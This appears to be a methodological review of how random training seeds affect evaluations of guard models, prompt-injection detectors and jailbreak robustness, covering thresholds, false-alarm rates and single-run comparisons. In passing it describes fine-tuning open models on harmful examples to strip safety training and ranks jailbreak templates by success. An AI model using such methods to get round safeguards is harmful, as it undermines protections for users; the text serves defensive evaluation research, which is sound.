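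Averaging the middle-layer results over three datasets reduced the three spreads to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The reduction was slightly larger than the factor of √3 (about 1.7) expected if the other two datasets varied about as much as SciQ and a seed's results on the three datasets were unrelated. Seeds that produced good probes for one dataset therefore don't seem to have produced good probes for the others.

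Stacey and colleagues conclude that their main results, which use one seed, are reliable. This is reasonable for the overall decline on unfamiliar data, which appears across many models and datasets, but less so for individual numbers. For example, the last-layer probe trained on a different task scored −0.33 in the single run, which suggests it ranked answers much worse than chance. Its average over five runs was −0.02, about the same as chance.

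### Standard deviations from repeated evaluation

Some published standard deviations for guard models measure variation from sampling rather than retraining. DynaGuard is a family of guard models that check conversations against rules written by the operator, such as a ban on offering refunds. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations from two to six runs per benchmark, each evaluating the same trained model with a different sampling seed.

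DynaGuard-8B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.41 points on the benchmark built for it and 0.07 on WildGuard's. These figures show that the model's verdicts are stable across repeated sampling, but they don't show that a retrained copy would perform similarly.

A reader who sees only "six seeds" beside a table in Hoover and colleagues' paper could easily think that each model was trained six times. The paper's description of its method makes clear that this was not the case. The models tested also include GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model that Hoover and colleagues could not have retrained, and other developers' guard models.

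Standard deviations from sampling are not always smaller than those from training. On the DynaGuard benchmark, the older guard model WildGuard had a standard deviation of 18.6 points. Google's ShieldGemma varied by 5 to 12 points on all seven benchmarks.

### How certain the estimates are

Most of these studies train only a few models. Islam and colleagues, the LR-GUARD paper and Luo and colleagues used three seeds per recipe, and Shire and Kim used five. Among the guard-model studies compared here, only Alderete and colleagues used more than five, with fifteen runs for most designs. The compute needed for training partly explains the small numbers, especially for models with billions of parameters, but DistilBERT takes little compute to train.

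Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the standard deviation across seeds. If results are roughly normally distributed, its 95% interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For DeBERTa's false alarm rate on the 872 harmless prompts, that interval is 3 to 15 percentage points. Even 3 points would be about twice the largest standard deviation possible if each prompt's result varied independently across seeds.

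## How seeds move thresholds and false alarms

Most of the false-positive rates compared so far are for a threshold of 0.5. At any fixed threshold, the false-positive rate depends on both how a guard model ranks prompts and the scores it gives them, from 0 to 1. A new seed can shift the scores while barely changing the ranking, so two runs that rank prompts similarly may flag very different numbers of them.

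### Same ranking, different false alarms

A classifier with two classes computes a number z and converts it to a score, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0. Suppose that two runs differ only in that run B's z is 1.2 higher for every prompt:

| Prompts | Scores in run A | Scores in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (4) | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.73 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 |
| Harmless (5) | 0.82, 0.38, 0.27, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.94, 0.67, 0.55, 0.31, 0.06 |

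In both runs, the harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of the 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so AUROC is 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, both runs catch all four harmful prompts, but run A flags one of the five harmless prompts and run B flags three. Raising run B's threshold to 0.77 gives the same verdicts as run A.

Retuning works here because the prompts stay in the same order. It cannot help when the seed changes the order, and AUROC may barely fall when that happens. If one run moves 1% of harmless prompts from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC falls by only 0.01, but any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those prompts would also miss every attack.

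### Tuned thresholds in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim tuned a separate threshold for each run of their prompt-injection detectors. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the highest F1 on 3,989 validation prompts. For the five DeBERTa runs, the best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. DistilBERT's ranged from 0.112 to 0.664, and the word-frequency detector's was 0.518 in every run.

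The DeBERTa runs nevertheless performed almost identically on the ordinary test set. Shire and Kim report the same average F1 and seed spread, to four decimal places, as they do for a threshold of 0.5. This looks more like a copying error than a coincidence, but their sweep over all thresholds shows that F1 is nearly flat across most of the range.

F1 changes little as the threshold moves because few prompts have intermediate scores. One DeBERTa run scored 62.8% of the 1,472 harmless stress prompts at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above. Moving its threshold between those values would reclassify at most about 5% of them. Scores on ordinary prompts are probably even more polarised.

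The curve is so flat that a few validation prompts can decide which threshold scores highest. If F1 on the validation set were 0.988, the same as the test average, there would be about 50 errors, and one error more or less would change F1 by only about 0.0002. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) describes this problem as a winner's curse, in which a poor threshold can score highest by luck when data is limited. The problem can arise without any retraining. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports that the F1-optimal threshold varied widely across random resamples even when the underlying distribution of forecasts stayed the same.

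Much of the range from 0.01 to 0.904 is therefore probably noise in choosing the threshold. Shire and Kim's temperature scaling results also support this. Temperature scaling divides every z by a constant T so that scores better match the observed frequency of attacks. The best T was 2.02 for DeBERTa, with a spread of 0.07 across seeds, and 1.82 for DistilBERT, with a spread of 0.06. All the runs were overconfident to nearly the same degree, so the seed hardly changed the scale of their scores on familiar prompts.

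### What retuning does not repair

Shire and Kim also looked for any threshold at which a detector kept an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary prompts and flagged at most 10% of the 872 harmless prompts from public collections. None existed for any run of any detector. The table shows the share of the 872 prompts flagged under three ways of setting the threshold, with seed spreads:

| Detector | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned for validation F1 | Lowest possible with F1 ≥ 0.95 | AUROC on ordinary prompts |
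|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 31.4% ± 5.3 | 32.8% ± 6.4 | 22.6% ± 5.8 | 0.9983 ± 0.0004 |
| DistilBERT | 46.1% ± 6.4 | 47.1% ± 6.2 | 27.7% ± 9.9 | 0.9974 ± 0.0002 |
| Word frequency | 46.2% | 45.1% | 24.1% | 0.9941 |

Even with the most favourable threshold for each run, the false alarm rate was 15.0% for the best DeBERTa seed and 31.1% for the worst, about twice as high. For DistilBERT, the worst seed produced three times as many false alarms as the best. Shire and Kim found these thresholds using the test labels, so a developer could not count on doing as well.

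The lower false-alarm rates also come with more missed attacks. A detector that raises no false alarms on ordinary prompts can miss about 9.5% of attacks and still have an F1 of 0.95. DeBERTa's published scores imply that it misses only about 1.3% at a threshold of 0.5.

Five runs are too few to say whether any of these rules gives a smaller spread than another, but there is no sign that retuning makes the runs more alike. This is probably because many of the false alarms have very high scores. A threshold high enough to allow a harmless prompt scored at 0.99 will also miss many attacks. The seed affects which groups of harmless prompts get such high scores, and retuning the threshold cannot change those scores.

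Temperature scaling cannot change the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 either, because dividing the logit z by a positive number never changes its sign. It roughly halved the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of Shire and Kim's detectors, but the share of harmless stress prompts flagged at 0.5 stayed exactly the same.

Calibration also varies greatly from one dataset to another. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine released guard models. WildGuard's calibration error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. Fitting a temperature on one of the seven prompt sets lowered WildGuard's average error across all seven only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Liu and colleagues tested one checkpoint of each model, so their results don't show how much calibration on unfamiliar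 data depends on the seed.

A slightly lower threshold would also catch few of the attacks that the released detectors in *Confidently Wrong* missed, because the detectors gave those attacks scores very close to 0.

### When the seed changes strictness

A different detector shows a seed effect that retuning probably would repair. *TRACE*, by Garg, Yu and colleagues, stands for Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing. The detector reads a language model's internal activations as the model writes, and predicts whether the finished response is harmful. Garg and colleagues trained it with three seeds for each of several models and datasets. These are the results for responses from Qwen3-8B, where the limit is again the largest spread possible if each verdict varied independently between runs:

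| Test set | AUROC | F1 | False-positive rate at 0.5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 0.838 ± 0.004 | 3.5% ± 1.3 | 0.5 |
| S-Eval | 0.984 ± 0.001 | 0.930 ± 0.011 | 6.1% ± 2.8 | 1.1 |

AUROC barely changes across seeds, but the spread of the false-positive rate is 36% of its mean on WildGuard and 46% on S-Eval. Both spreads are about two and a half times the limit, so many safe responses must have crossed the threshold together.

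The paper's main results come from seed 42, which flagged 5.0% of the safe WildGuard responses. Given the three-run mean, the other two runs must have averaged about 2.8%. The published F1 scores imply that seed 42 caught about 90% of the harmful responses and the other two about 83%. Seed 42's detector was therefore stricter, but not clearly better or worse. Seed 42 also flagged more safe responses on S-Eval, at 8.8% compared with an average of about 4.7% for the others. Setting a separate threshold for each run would probably bring the runs much closer together.

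These spreads reflect changes in the data split as well as the seed, because seeds 43 and 44 also changed which responses went into training and which into validation. All three runs reused a component, trained with seed 42, that sorts activations into recurring patterns, so the figures leave out any variation from retraining it.

### Recall at a strict false-positive rate

Applications often need a much lower false-positive rate than a threshold of 0.5 provides, because attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only 7% of the prompts flagged by their DeBERTa detector would be attacks. False alarms are even more likely when a guard model checks a long document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 overlapping pieces. If each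 piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the document is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰², or 98%.

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore a common measure. It is more sensitive to small differences between runs than AUROC is. Suppose that harmless and harmful prompts both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that a new seed reduces the distance between their averages from 3.0 to 2.8:

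| Distance between averages | AUROC | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.983 | 95.7% | 75.0% |
| 2.8 | 0.976 | 93.6% | 68.2% |

AUROC falls by less than 0.01, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls by nearly seven points. At a strict threshold, many harmful prompts score close to the threshold, so a small change in scores can move many of them across it. Few harmless prompts score that high, so changing the false-positive rate even slightly requires moving the threshold a lot. In the first row of the table, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would raise recall by more than a point.

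The threshold is also hard to estimate. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten highest scores. If a developer sets the threshold to flag a share p of n harmless prompts, the false-positive rate on new prompts of the same kind has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 1% and n = 1,000, that is 0.3 percentage points, or nearly a third of the target.

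An experiment with a watermark detector fits this formula well. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports results from 20 random splits, each with 200 examples for setting a threshold and 800 for testing it. The target false-positive rate was 5%, but the rate in testing ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The formula predicts 1.7 points, allowing for sampling error in both parts of the split. Recall had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, even without any retraining. Some of the variation in recall between seeds at a fixed false-positive rate can therefore come from setting each threshold on too few harmless prompts.

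### Carrying a threshold over to a new checkpoint

Keeping the old threshold after retraining a guard model with the same recipe can cause many more false alarms. If the scores of harmless prompts are roughly normal, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If the new checkpoint scores every prompt 1.3 standard deviations higher, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts. AUROC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts have risen equally.

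Jumps of this size do happen when the model underneath a detector changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained small classifiers on language models' activations and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They replaced the language models with updated versions and left the classifiers and thresholds unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one other. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case.

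In the nine cases of the study's first phase, Shire and Kim set the threshold again using stored harmless prompts, which required no new labels. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Retraining with a new seed may affect the threshold less than updating the underlying model does. But TRACE's false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 differed by a factor of nearly two between runs, even on a familiar kind of data. Resetting a threshold takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it for every new checkpoint, even when the training recipe hasn't changed.

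Resetting the threshold guarantees the target false-alarm rate only on harmless prompts like those used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, one jailbreak detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four chat models it was applied to. The best threshold for catching attacks also varies by dataset. For the malicious-prompt classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another.

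### Three ways to report results across seeds

Researchers can apply the same threshold to every run, tune a threshold for each run, or use a measure such as AUROC that needs no threshold. The choice affects how large the spread across seeds appears.

Scoring every run at the same threshold, usually 0.5, shows what users would get from the default setting. Differences in strictness between runs then count as part of the spread, which is right if developers will deploy the model that way. But a shared threshold can be unfair to detectors whose scores suit a different one. ProtectAI's released detector had an F1 of 0.904 on Shire and Kim's ordinary test set at 0.5, and 0.929 at a tuned threshold of 0.002. The tuned threshold also raised the share of harmless stress prompts flagged from 21.6% to 32.2%.

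Tuning the threshold separately for each run is closer to careful deployment, provided that the tuning and test prompts are different. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its 1% thresholds on the same harmless texts used for testing, and says this favours the detectors. The tuning goal also matters. Maximising F1 left the DeBERTa thresholds scattered over nearly the whole range, whereas tuning to a target false-positive rate directly controls how often harmless prompts are flagged, which users will notice.

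AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. *SENTRA* (2025), on detecting machine-written text, uses it for the main results because a threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary and tuning the threshold is a separate, difficult problem. AUROC is reasonable for comparing how well models rank texts, but it alone would not have shown that TRACE's false alarms nearly doubled between seeds.

The most informative way to report a guard model's results would be to set each run's threshold to give a stated false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts, then report the mean and seed spread of recall and of the false-positive rate on each stress set, along with AUROC. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* does part of this by reporting AUROC and recall at a stated false-positive rate, and by naming the texts used to set the threshold. Also reporting results at a threshold of 0.5 would help identify the cause of the seed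 spread. If the spread is much smaller with per-run thresholds than at 0.5, the runs differed mainly in strictness. If it is about as large, as it was for the harmless security-related prompts in PIDS-Bench, the runs rank those prompts differently relative to attacks.

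## What a single-run comparison can show

All of these ways of reporting results require several training runs per recipe, but many papers have only one. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, describes single-run reporting as common practice in computer vision. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers studying how fine-tuning affects the safety of chat models also usually run each experiment once because of the compute required.

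When each training recipe is run only once, a comparison of the two resulting guard models can establish only that one checkpoint is better than the other. Readers may also conclude that the winning recipe is better on that base model, so a developer who retrained both models should expect the same winner, or that the recipe's advantage would hold on other base models. One run of each recipe can't establish either of these broader conclusions.

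### Checkpoints, recipes and procedures

To show that one checkpoint beats another, a researcher needs only enough test items. Suppose that, of n items, checkpoint A alone gets b right and checkpoint B alone gets c right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and if the items are independent, its standard error is at most √(b + c)/n.

Two runs of FoodGuard-4B, the guard model for food-related harm, used the same recipe with different seeds. On 1,062 prompts disguised with one unfamiliar jailbreak, the run with seed 42 missed 103 and the run with seed 43 missed 4. The gap is 9.3 points with a standard error of at most one point, so the second checkpoint is clearly better on these prompts. A reader who assumed the gap came from a difference in recipes would be wrong, and more test prompts would only make that conclusion look more certain.

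A single run can still disprove a claim about a recipe. The seed 42 run is enough to show that FoodGuard's recipe doesn't reliably produce a model that catches this attack.

To show that one training recipe beats another, a researcher has to compare averages over training seeds. Shire and Kim did this when they added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data of their prompt-injection detectors and retrained each detector with the same five seeds. DistilBERT's average false-positive rate on the 872 harmless prompts from public collections fell from 46.1% to 39.0%. Resampling the prompts gave a 95% interval of 5.8 to 8.4 points for the reduction, but a paired t-test across the five seeds gave p = 0.13. The interval is narrow because it treats these ten checkpoints as fixed. The t-test accounts for variation between seeds, which matters for judging whether the new data would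 help on average over other seeds, so Shire and Kim rightly call the reduction suggestive but not established.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between an artifact, which is one particular trained model, and the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data, initialization method and loss function. They focused on pretraining. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, mostly using a few released checkpoints, so a finding about "BERT" might be true only of those checkpoints.

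Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT's smaller version with different initial weights and data orders. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the copies. But it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than the copies on SQuAD, a question-answering test. They could not reproduce the original training setup exactly, and the small differences may explain some of this. Researchers with only the original checkpoint could not have known that its scores on these two tasks were unusual for the training procedure.

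A guard model comes from one pretraining run and one fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning with several seeds allows a conclusion about the recipe, but that recipe still includes a base model from a single pretraining run.

### The chance that single runs reverse the order

Suppose that a recipe's score varies normally across seeds, with mean μ₁ and seed spread σ₁, and that a second recipe has mean μ₂ and spread σ₂. Let Δ be the distance between the two means. If a researcher trains each recipe once, independently, the difference between the two scores is normal with mean Δ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The worse recipe wins whenever that difference falls below zero, which has probability

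Φ(−Δ/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both recipes have the same seed spread, single runs reverse a true gap of one spread 24% of the time, a gap of two spreads 8% of the time and a gap of three spreads 2% of the time.

The table applies the formula to Shire and Kim's two fine-tuned detectors at a threshold of 0.5, using the five-run means and spreads in place of the true ones:

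| Test | DeBERTa-v3 | DistilBERT | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary test set | 0.988 ± 0.0008 | 0.983 ± 0.0017 | 0.3% |
| F1, four specialised domains | 0.960 ± 0.010 | 0.889 ± 0.021 | 0.1% |
| False positives, public collections | 31.4% ± 5.3 | 46.1% ± 6.4 | 4% |
| False positives, both harmless stress sets combined | 38.3% ± 4.7 | 47.0% ± 8.2 | 18% |
| False positives, reformatted prompts | 81.1% ± 6.2 | 78.3% ± 9.6 | 40% |
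| False positives, prompts written for the benchmark | 48.1% ± 8.6 | 48.4% ± 7.9 | 49% |

On the ordinary test set, the detectors differ by only half a point of F1, but comparing one run of each would almost always rank them correctly. On the combined stress sets, the gap is nearly nine points, yet one such comparison in six would rank them wrongly. If the spread were 7.0 points, the largest consistent with DistilBERT's other figures, the chance of a wrong ranking would be 15%. On the prompts written for the benchmark, a single-run comparison would rank them wrongly about half the time.

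A single-run comparison can be reliable even on unfamiliar data if the gap between the models is large relative to the spread across seeds. DistilBERT fails to detect attacks phrased for programming, which lowers its F1 on the four domains so much that DeBERTa would score higher in almost every such comparison.

The percentages are rough because five runs don't estimate a mean precisely. The gap of 8.8 points on the combined sets has a standard error of about 4.2 points, and with that uncertainty alone, the true chance of a reversal could be anywhere from about 3% to nearly 50%. The normal curve is also a poor fit when most runs score close to 0% or 100%, or when one run in five fails badly. A researcher with several runs of each recipe can avoid assuming a distribution by comparing every run of one recipe with every run of the other and counting how often the order reverses.

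In Shire and Kim's results, with the most favourable threshold for each run, DeBERTa raised fewer false alarms on average than DistilBERT on the prompts from public collections, but the best DistilBERT run raised fewer than any of the five DeBERTa runs. A laboratory that compared only that DistilBERT run with a single DeBERTa run would have ranked DistilBERT first, whichever DeBERTa run it used.

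A single-run result is still some evidence. If one recipe were better by 8.8 points on the combined stress sets, and each recipe were equally likely to be the better one, a single-run win there would raise the probability that the winner is better from 50% to 82%. On the prompts written for the benchmark, where the measured gap is 0.3 points, a win would raise it only to 51%.

### A ranking that changed with the seed

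A study of chat models contains a clearer reversal. Fine-tuning an openly released chat model on harmful examples quickly removes its safety training, and anyone who downloads the model can do this. RepNoise and BECON are defences that alter the model before release to make such fine-tuning less effective. Nguyen, Le and colleagues introduced BECON in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) and compared it with RepNoise by fine-tuning protected copies of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples. They then asked each fine-tuned model 699 malicious questions and recorded the percentage of responses that a moderation model flagged as harmful, so lower scores are better.

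Their main comparison used one seed to save computing time. RepNoise won clearly in two of the twelve attack settings, so Nguyen and colleagues ran both defences with two more seeds in those settings:

| Attack setting | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |
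| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 0.8 |

RepNoise won on the first seed in both settings and lost on the other two seeds. Its first-seed lead in the second setting was 24.7 points, with an item-sampling error of about 2 points. By the usual test over items, this lead was overwhelming evidence for RepNoise, but it did not predict the results of the next two runs.

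At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise has the slightly better mean because one of its runs did very well, but BECON won two times out of three. A normal curve does not fit scores like 9.6, 42.2 and 46.2, so the reversal formula would be misleading for this setting. A developer who plans to train once might well prefer BECON because its result is much easier to predict.

Nguyen and colleagues reran these two settings because RepNoise had done well in them, and settings picked for that reason are likely to include lucky runs. The two later seeds are therefore fairer evidence, and on those BECON leads by an average of 16 points in the first setting and 11 in the second. They did not rerun the settings where BECON had won on its first seed, so some of those wins may also be luck. RepNoise's smaller leads in two other settings also rest on one seed.

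*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness score of its fine-tuned Llama models over five seeds. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that, according to the paper, a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion.

That risk is probably smaller than the overlap suggests. A researcher would normally test the same checkpoint at both temperatures, and whatever made it unusually harmful would tend to raise both scores. Overlapping ranges are a bigger problem when each condition needs its own training run, such as a comparison of two training recipes.

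The same study cites two earlier papers with conflicting results on whether longer fine-tuning increases harmfulness. One found slightly less harmful behaviour after five epochs than after one, while the other found that harmfulness generally rose with more epochs. In the study's own five-seed averages, harmfulness rose or stayed level in all four combinations of model and dataset. Differences between seeds could explain the conflict, although the earlier papers also used different models and data.

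### Lucky runs and trial and error

Picard measured how much the random seed alone can change a model's accuracy. A small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds had accuracies from 89.0% to 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on the much larger ImageNet, using 50 seeds for each. The standard deviation there was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs of a network differed by up to 0.46 points. Picard notes that computer vision researchers treat gaps of about this size as real improvements, sometimes large enough to justify publication.

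Picard raises trial and error as a more realistic concern than a deliberate search through thousands of seeds for a lucky one, which few researchers would attempt. Each time researchers change a setting and retrain, they also get a new random outcome, even if the change itself does nothing, so keeping the best version selects partly for luck.

Seed variance can make a new recipe look much better than it is. Suppose a team trains a baseline once and tries ten versions of a new recipe, none of which is truly better or worse than the baseline. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to do best, so the best of the ten beats the baseline with probability 10/11, or 91%. If results are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the prompts from public collections has a standard deviation of 5.3 points,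 so the apparent improvement would average about eight points.

This kind of selection inflates only the score used to choose the model and any scores correlated with it. If a team chooses by F1 on ordinary validation data, the chosen model's stress-set score is close to a random draw, because the two scores are often nearly uncorrelated across seeds. But a team that repeatedly checks the stress set while developing its training recipe will overstate its results on that set.

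Picard's CIFAR-10 results don't show that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, although Picard concludes that some are. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard deviation across seeds could be up to 0.30 points if the seed affected whether each image was classified correctly independently of the others. Picard observed only 0.23. A seed that scores well on the test set may do no better than the others on new images, as Jordan later found for a similar network, and its published score would then overstate its accuracy on new images.

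### Claims of no difference

Some comparisons aim to show that two recipes perform equally well. Na, who built the small encoder guard LeanGuard, tested whether a guard model benefits from writing out its reasoning before the verdict. Na trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, one to write reasoning and then a verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Over three seeds, the reasoning version averaged an F1 of 81.35 and the verdict-only version 81.42, on a scale of 100. Na reports that no trained version had a seed spread above 0.4.

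A small gap alone doesn't show that two recipes perform equally well. If both spreads are 0.4, the difference of 0.07 points has a standard error of √(0.4²/3 + 0.4²/3), or 0.33. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 0.9 points either way, so reasoning might raise F1 by as much as 0.8 points or lower it by as much as 1.0. This is good evidence against a gain of two points, but it doesn't rule out a gain of half a point.

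A convincing claim of no difference therefore needs a margin. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter in practice, then checks that the whole interval lies inside that margin. Na's result would pass with a margin of one point and fail with a margin of half a point. Without a margin, noisy experiments would make the claim easier to support, because fewer runs and a larger spread make a significant difference harder to find. On the prompts written for PIDS-Bench, for example, the average false-positive rates of DeBERTa and DistilBERT are only 0.3 points apart, but the 95% interval extends about 12 points either way, so the two detectors could easily be very different.

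The claim also depends on what the test measures. Na's F1 figure is an average over 13 public tests, and an average can hide differences that matter to users. LeanGuard has an average F1 of 82.90, close to the 82.05 of GuardReasoner-1B, a released guard model that does write out its reasoning. But with thresholds set to give a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and GuardReasoner-1B only 10.1%.

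LeanGuard's 82.90 is a mean over three seeds, but GuardReasoner's 82.05 comes from one released checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues call this design a comparison with a fixed baseline. It can show that LeanGuard's recipe usually beats that checkpoint, but not that it beats GuardReasoner's recipe. If scores from GuardReasoner's recipe had a spread of 0.4 points across seeds, its true average could plausibly be as high as 82.8, which would leave almost no gap. Na claims only that a small encoder is enough to match the larger model.

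Na repeated the reasoning experiment on T5, a model with separate parts for reading and writing, and got a very different result. The version that wrote out its reasoning averaged 72.97, and the verdict-only version averaged 80.02. With spreads of at most 0.4, this seven-point gap is too large to be explained by seed variance. The Llama and T5 experiments each support a conclusion about recipes on one base model. Together they show that the effect of training on written reasoning depends on the base model, which more seeds on Llama alone could not have shown.

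### What fine-tuning seeds leave unvaried

Two base models with the same architecture and training data can behave differently, because pretraining also involves random choices. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for safety. They took 75 one-billion-parameter language models, which others had pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each, and gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. This produced 150 chat models, which answer users and sometimes refuse, unlike guard models.

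Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around its safety training. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues recorded the share of each model's responses that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models. With only 20 responses per prompt, sampling noise would keep even identical models from correlating perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's results are between two halves of its responses.

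| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 |

Changing the safety-training seed hardly affected which prompts a model refused. The pretraining seed had a much larger effect and accounted for about five sixths of the drop from the first row to the last. The pattern held for all 25 datasets, in smaller models, and when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data.

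Fixing the pretraining seed would not remove the variation. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed and initial weights, but on their own hardware. Models built on the original run and its two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models built on runs with the same data but different seeds. The two repeats used the same hardware and software, but the average correlation between models built on them was still only 0.851. Random differences in GPU rounding apparently grew during training until the repeats were almost as different as runs with different seeds.

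A researcher who varied only the safety-training seed would see correlations near 0.98 and might conclude that chance has very little effect on the results. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on the other model in 2.2% of cases if the two shared a pretraining run and in 25.3% if they shared only the data.

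Pretraining data affect how often a model fails to refuse more than they affect which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the average non-refusal rate to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed, although the intervals around these estimates are wide. When two datasets were compared using one model from each, their order disagreed with the averages over all six models per dataset in 23.4% of comparisons.

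The reversal formula gives nearly the same figure. Individual models' rates vary around their dataset's average with a standard deviation σ of 3.44 points, and the datasets' averages have a standard deviation τ of 3.5 points. If both distributions are normal, the average chance of reversal over all pairs of datasets is (1/π)·arctan(σ/τ), or 24.7%. When differences between recipes are about as large as differences between runs of the same recipe, about one in four single-run comparisons will rank the recipes in the wrong order.

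Using three pretraining runs per dataset, with one safety-training seed each, reduces the error from 3.44 points to 1.99. Using three safety-training seeds on a single pretraining run per dataset would help much less. If the variance shares apply here, the error would be about 3.0 points, and unlimited seeds would reduce it only to about 2.7, because all the models for a dataset would still share one pretraining run.

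These proportions may not carry over to guard models. The safety-training seed in this study changed only the order of the examples, while many guard models also start with a random classification head. Chang and colleagues note that a new pretraining seed adds less disagreement between predictions than a new fine-tuning seed in BERT models trained for ordinary tasks. The gender-stereotype results of D'Amour and colleagues also suggested that more of the variation came from fine-tuning. There seems to be no comparable experiment on guard models, so the share of variation that comes from pretraining is unknown.

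*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). At the largest size, 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. If a developer built a guard model on one of these two, repeating the fine-tuning would not reveal that the base model was unusual.

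A developer who will only ever use one base model can ignore variation between base models, but a paper that recommends a training method must account for it because readers will apply the method to different models. Sellam and colleagues recommend a paired design for such claims, in which researchers apply both the old and the new method to each of several pretrained models and compare the two results for each model. An unusually good or bad base model affects both results, so its effect partly cancels out.

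### The case for accepting single runs

The most common defence of single runs is that repeating them takes too much computing, and for pretraining this is a strong argument. Sellam and colleagues needed about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's specialised chips to train each copy of BERT, and Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for one pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Picard criticises the practice but accepts that one result is better than none. Picard observes that physicists often announce a first result quickly and others later confirm or refute it. In machine learning, the confirmation seldom follows.

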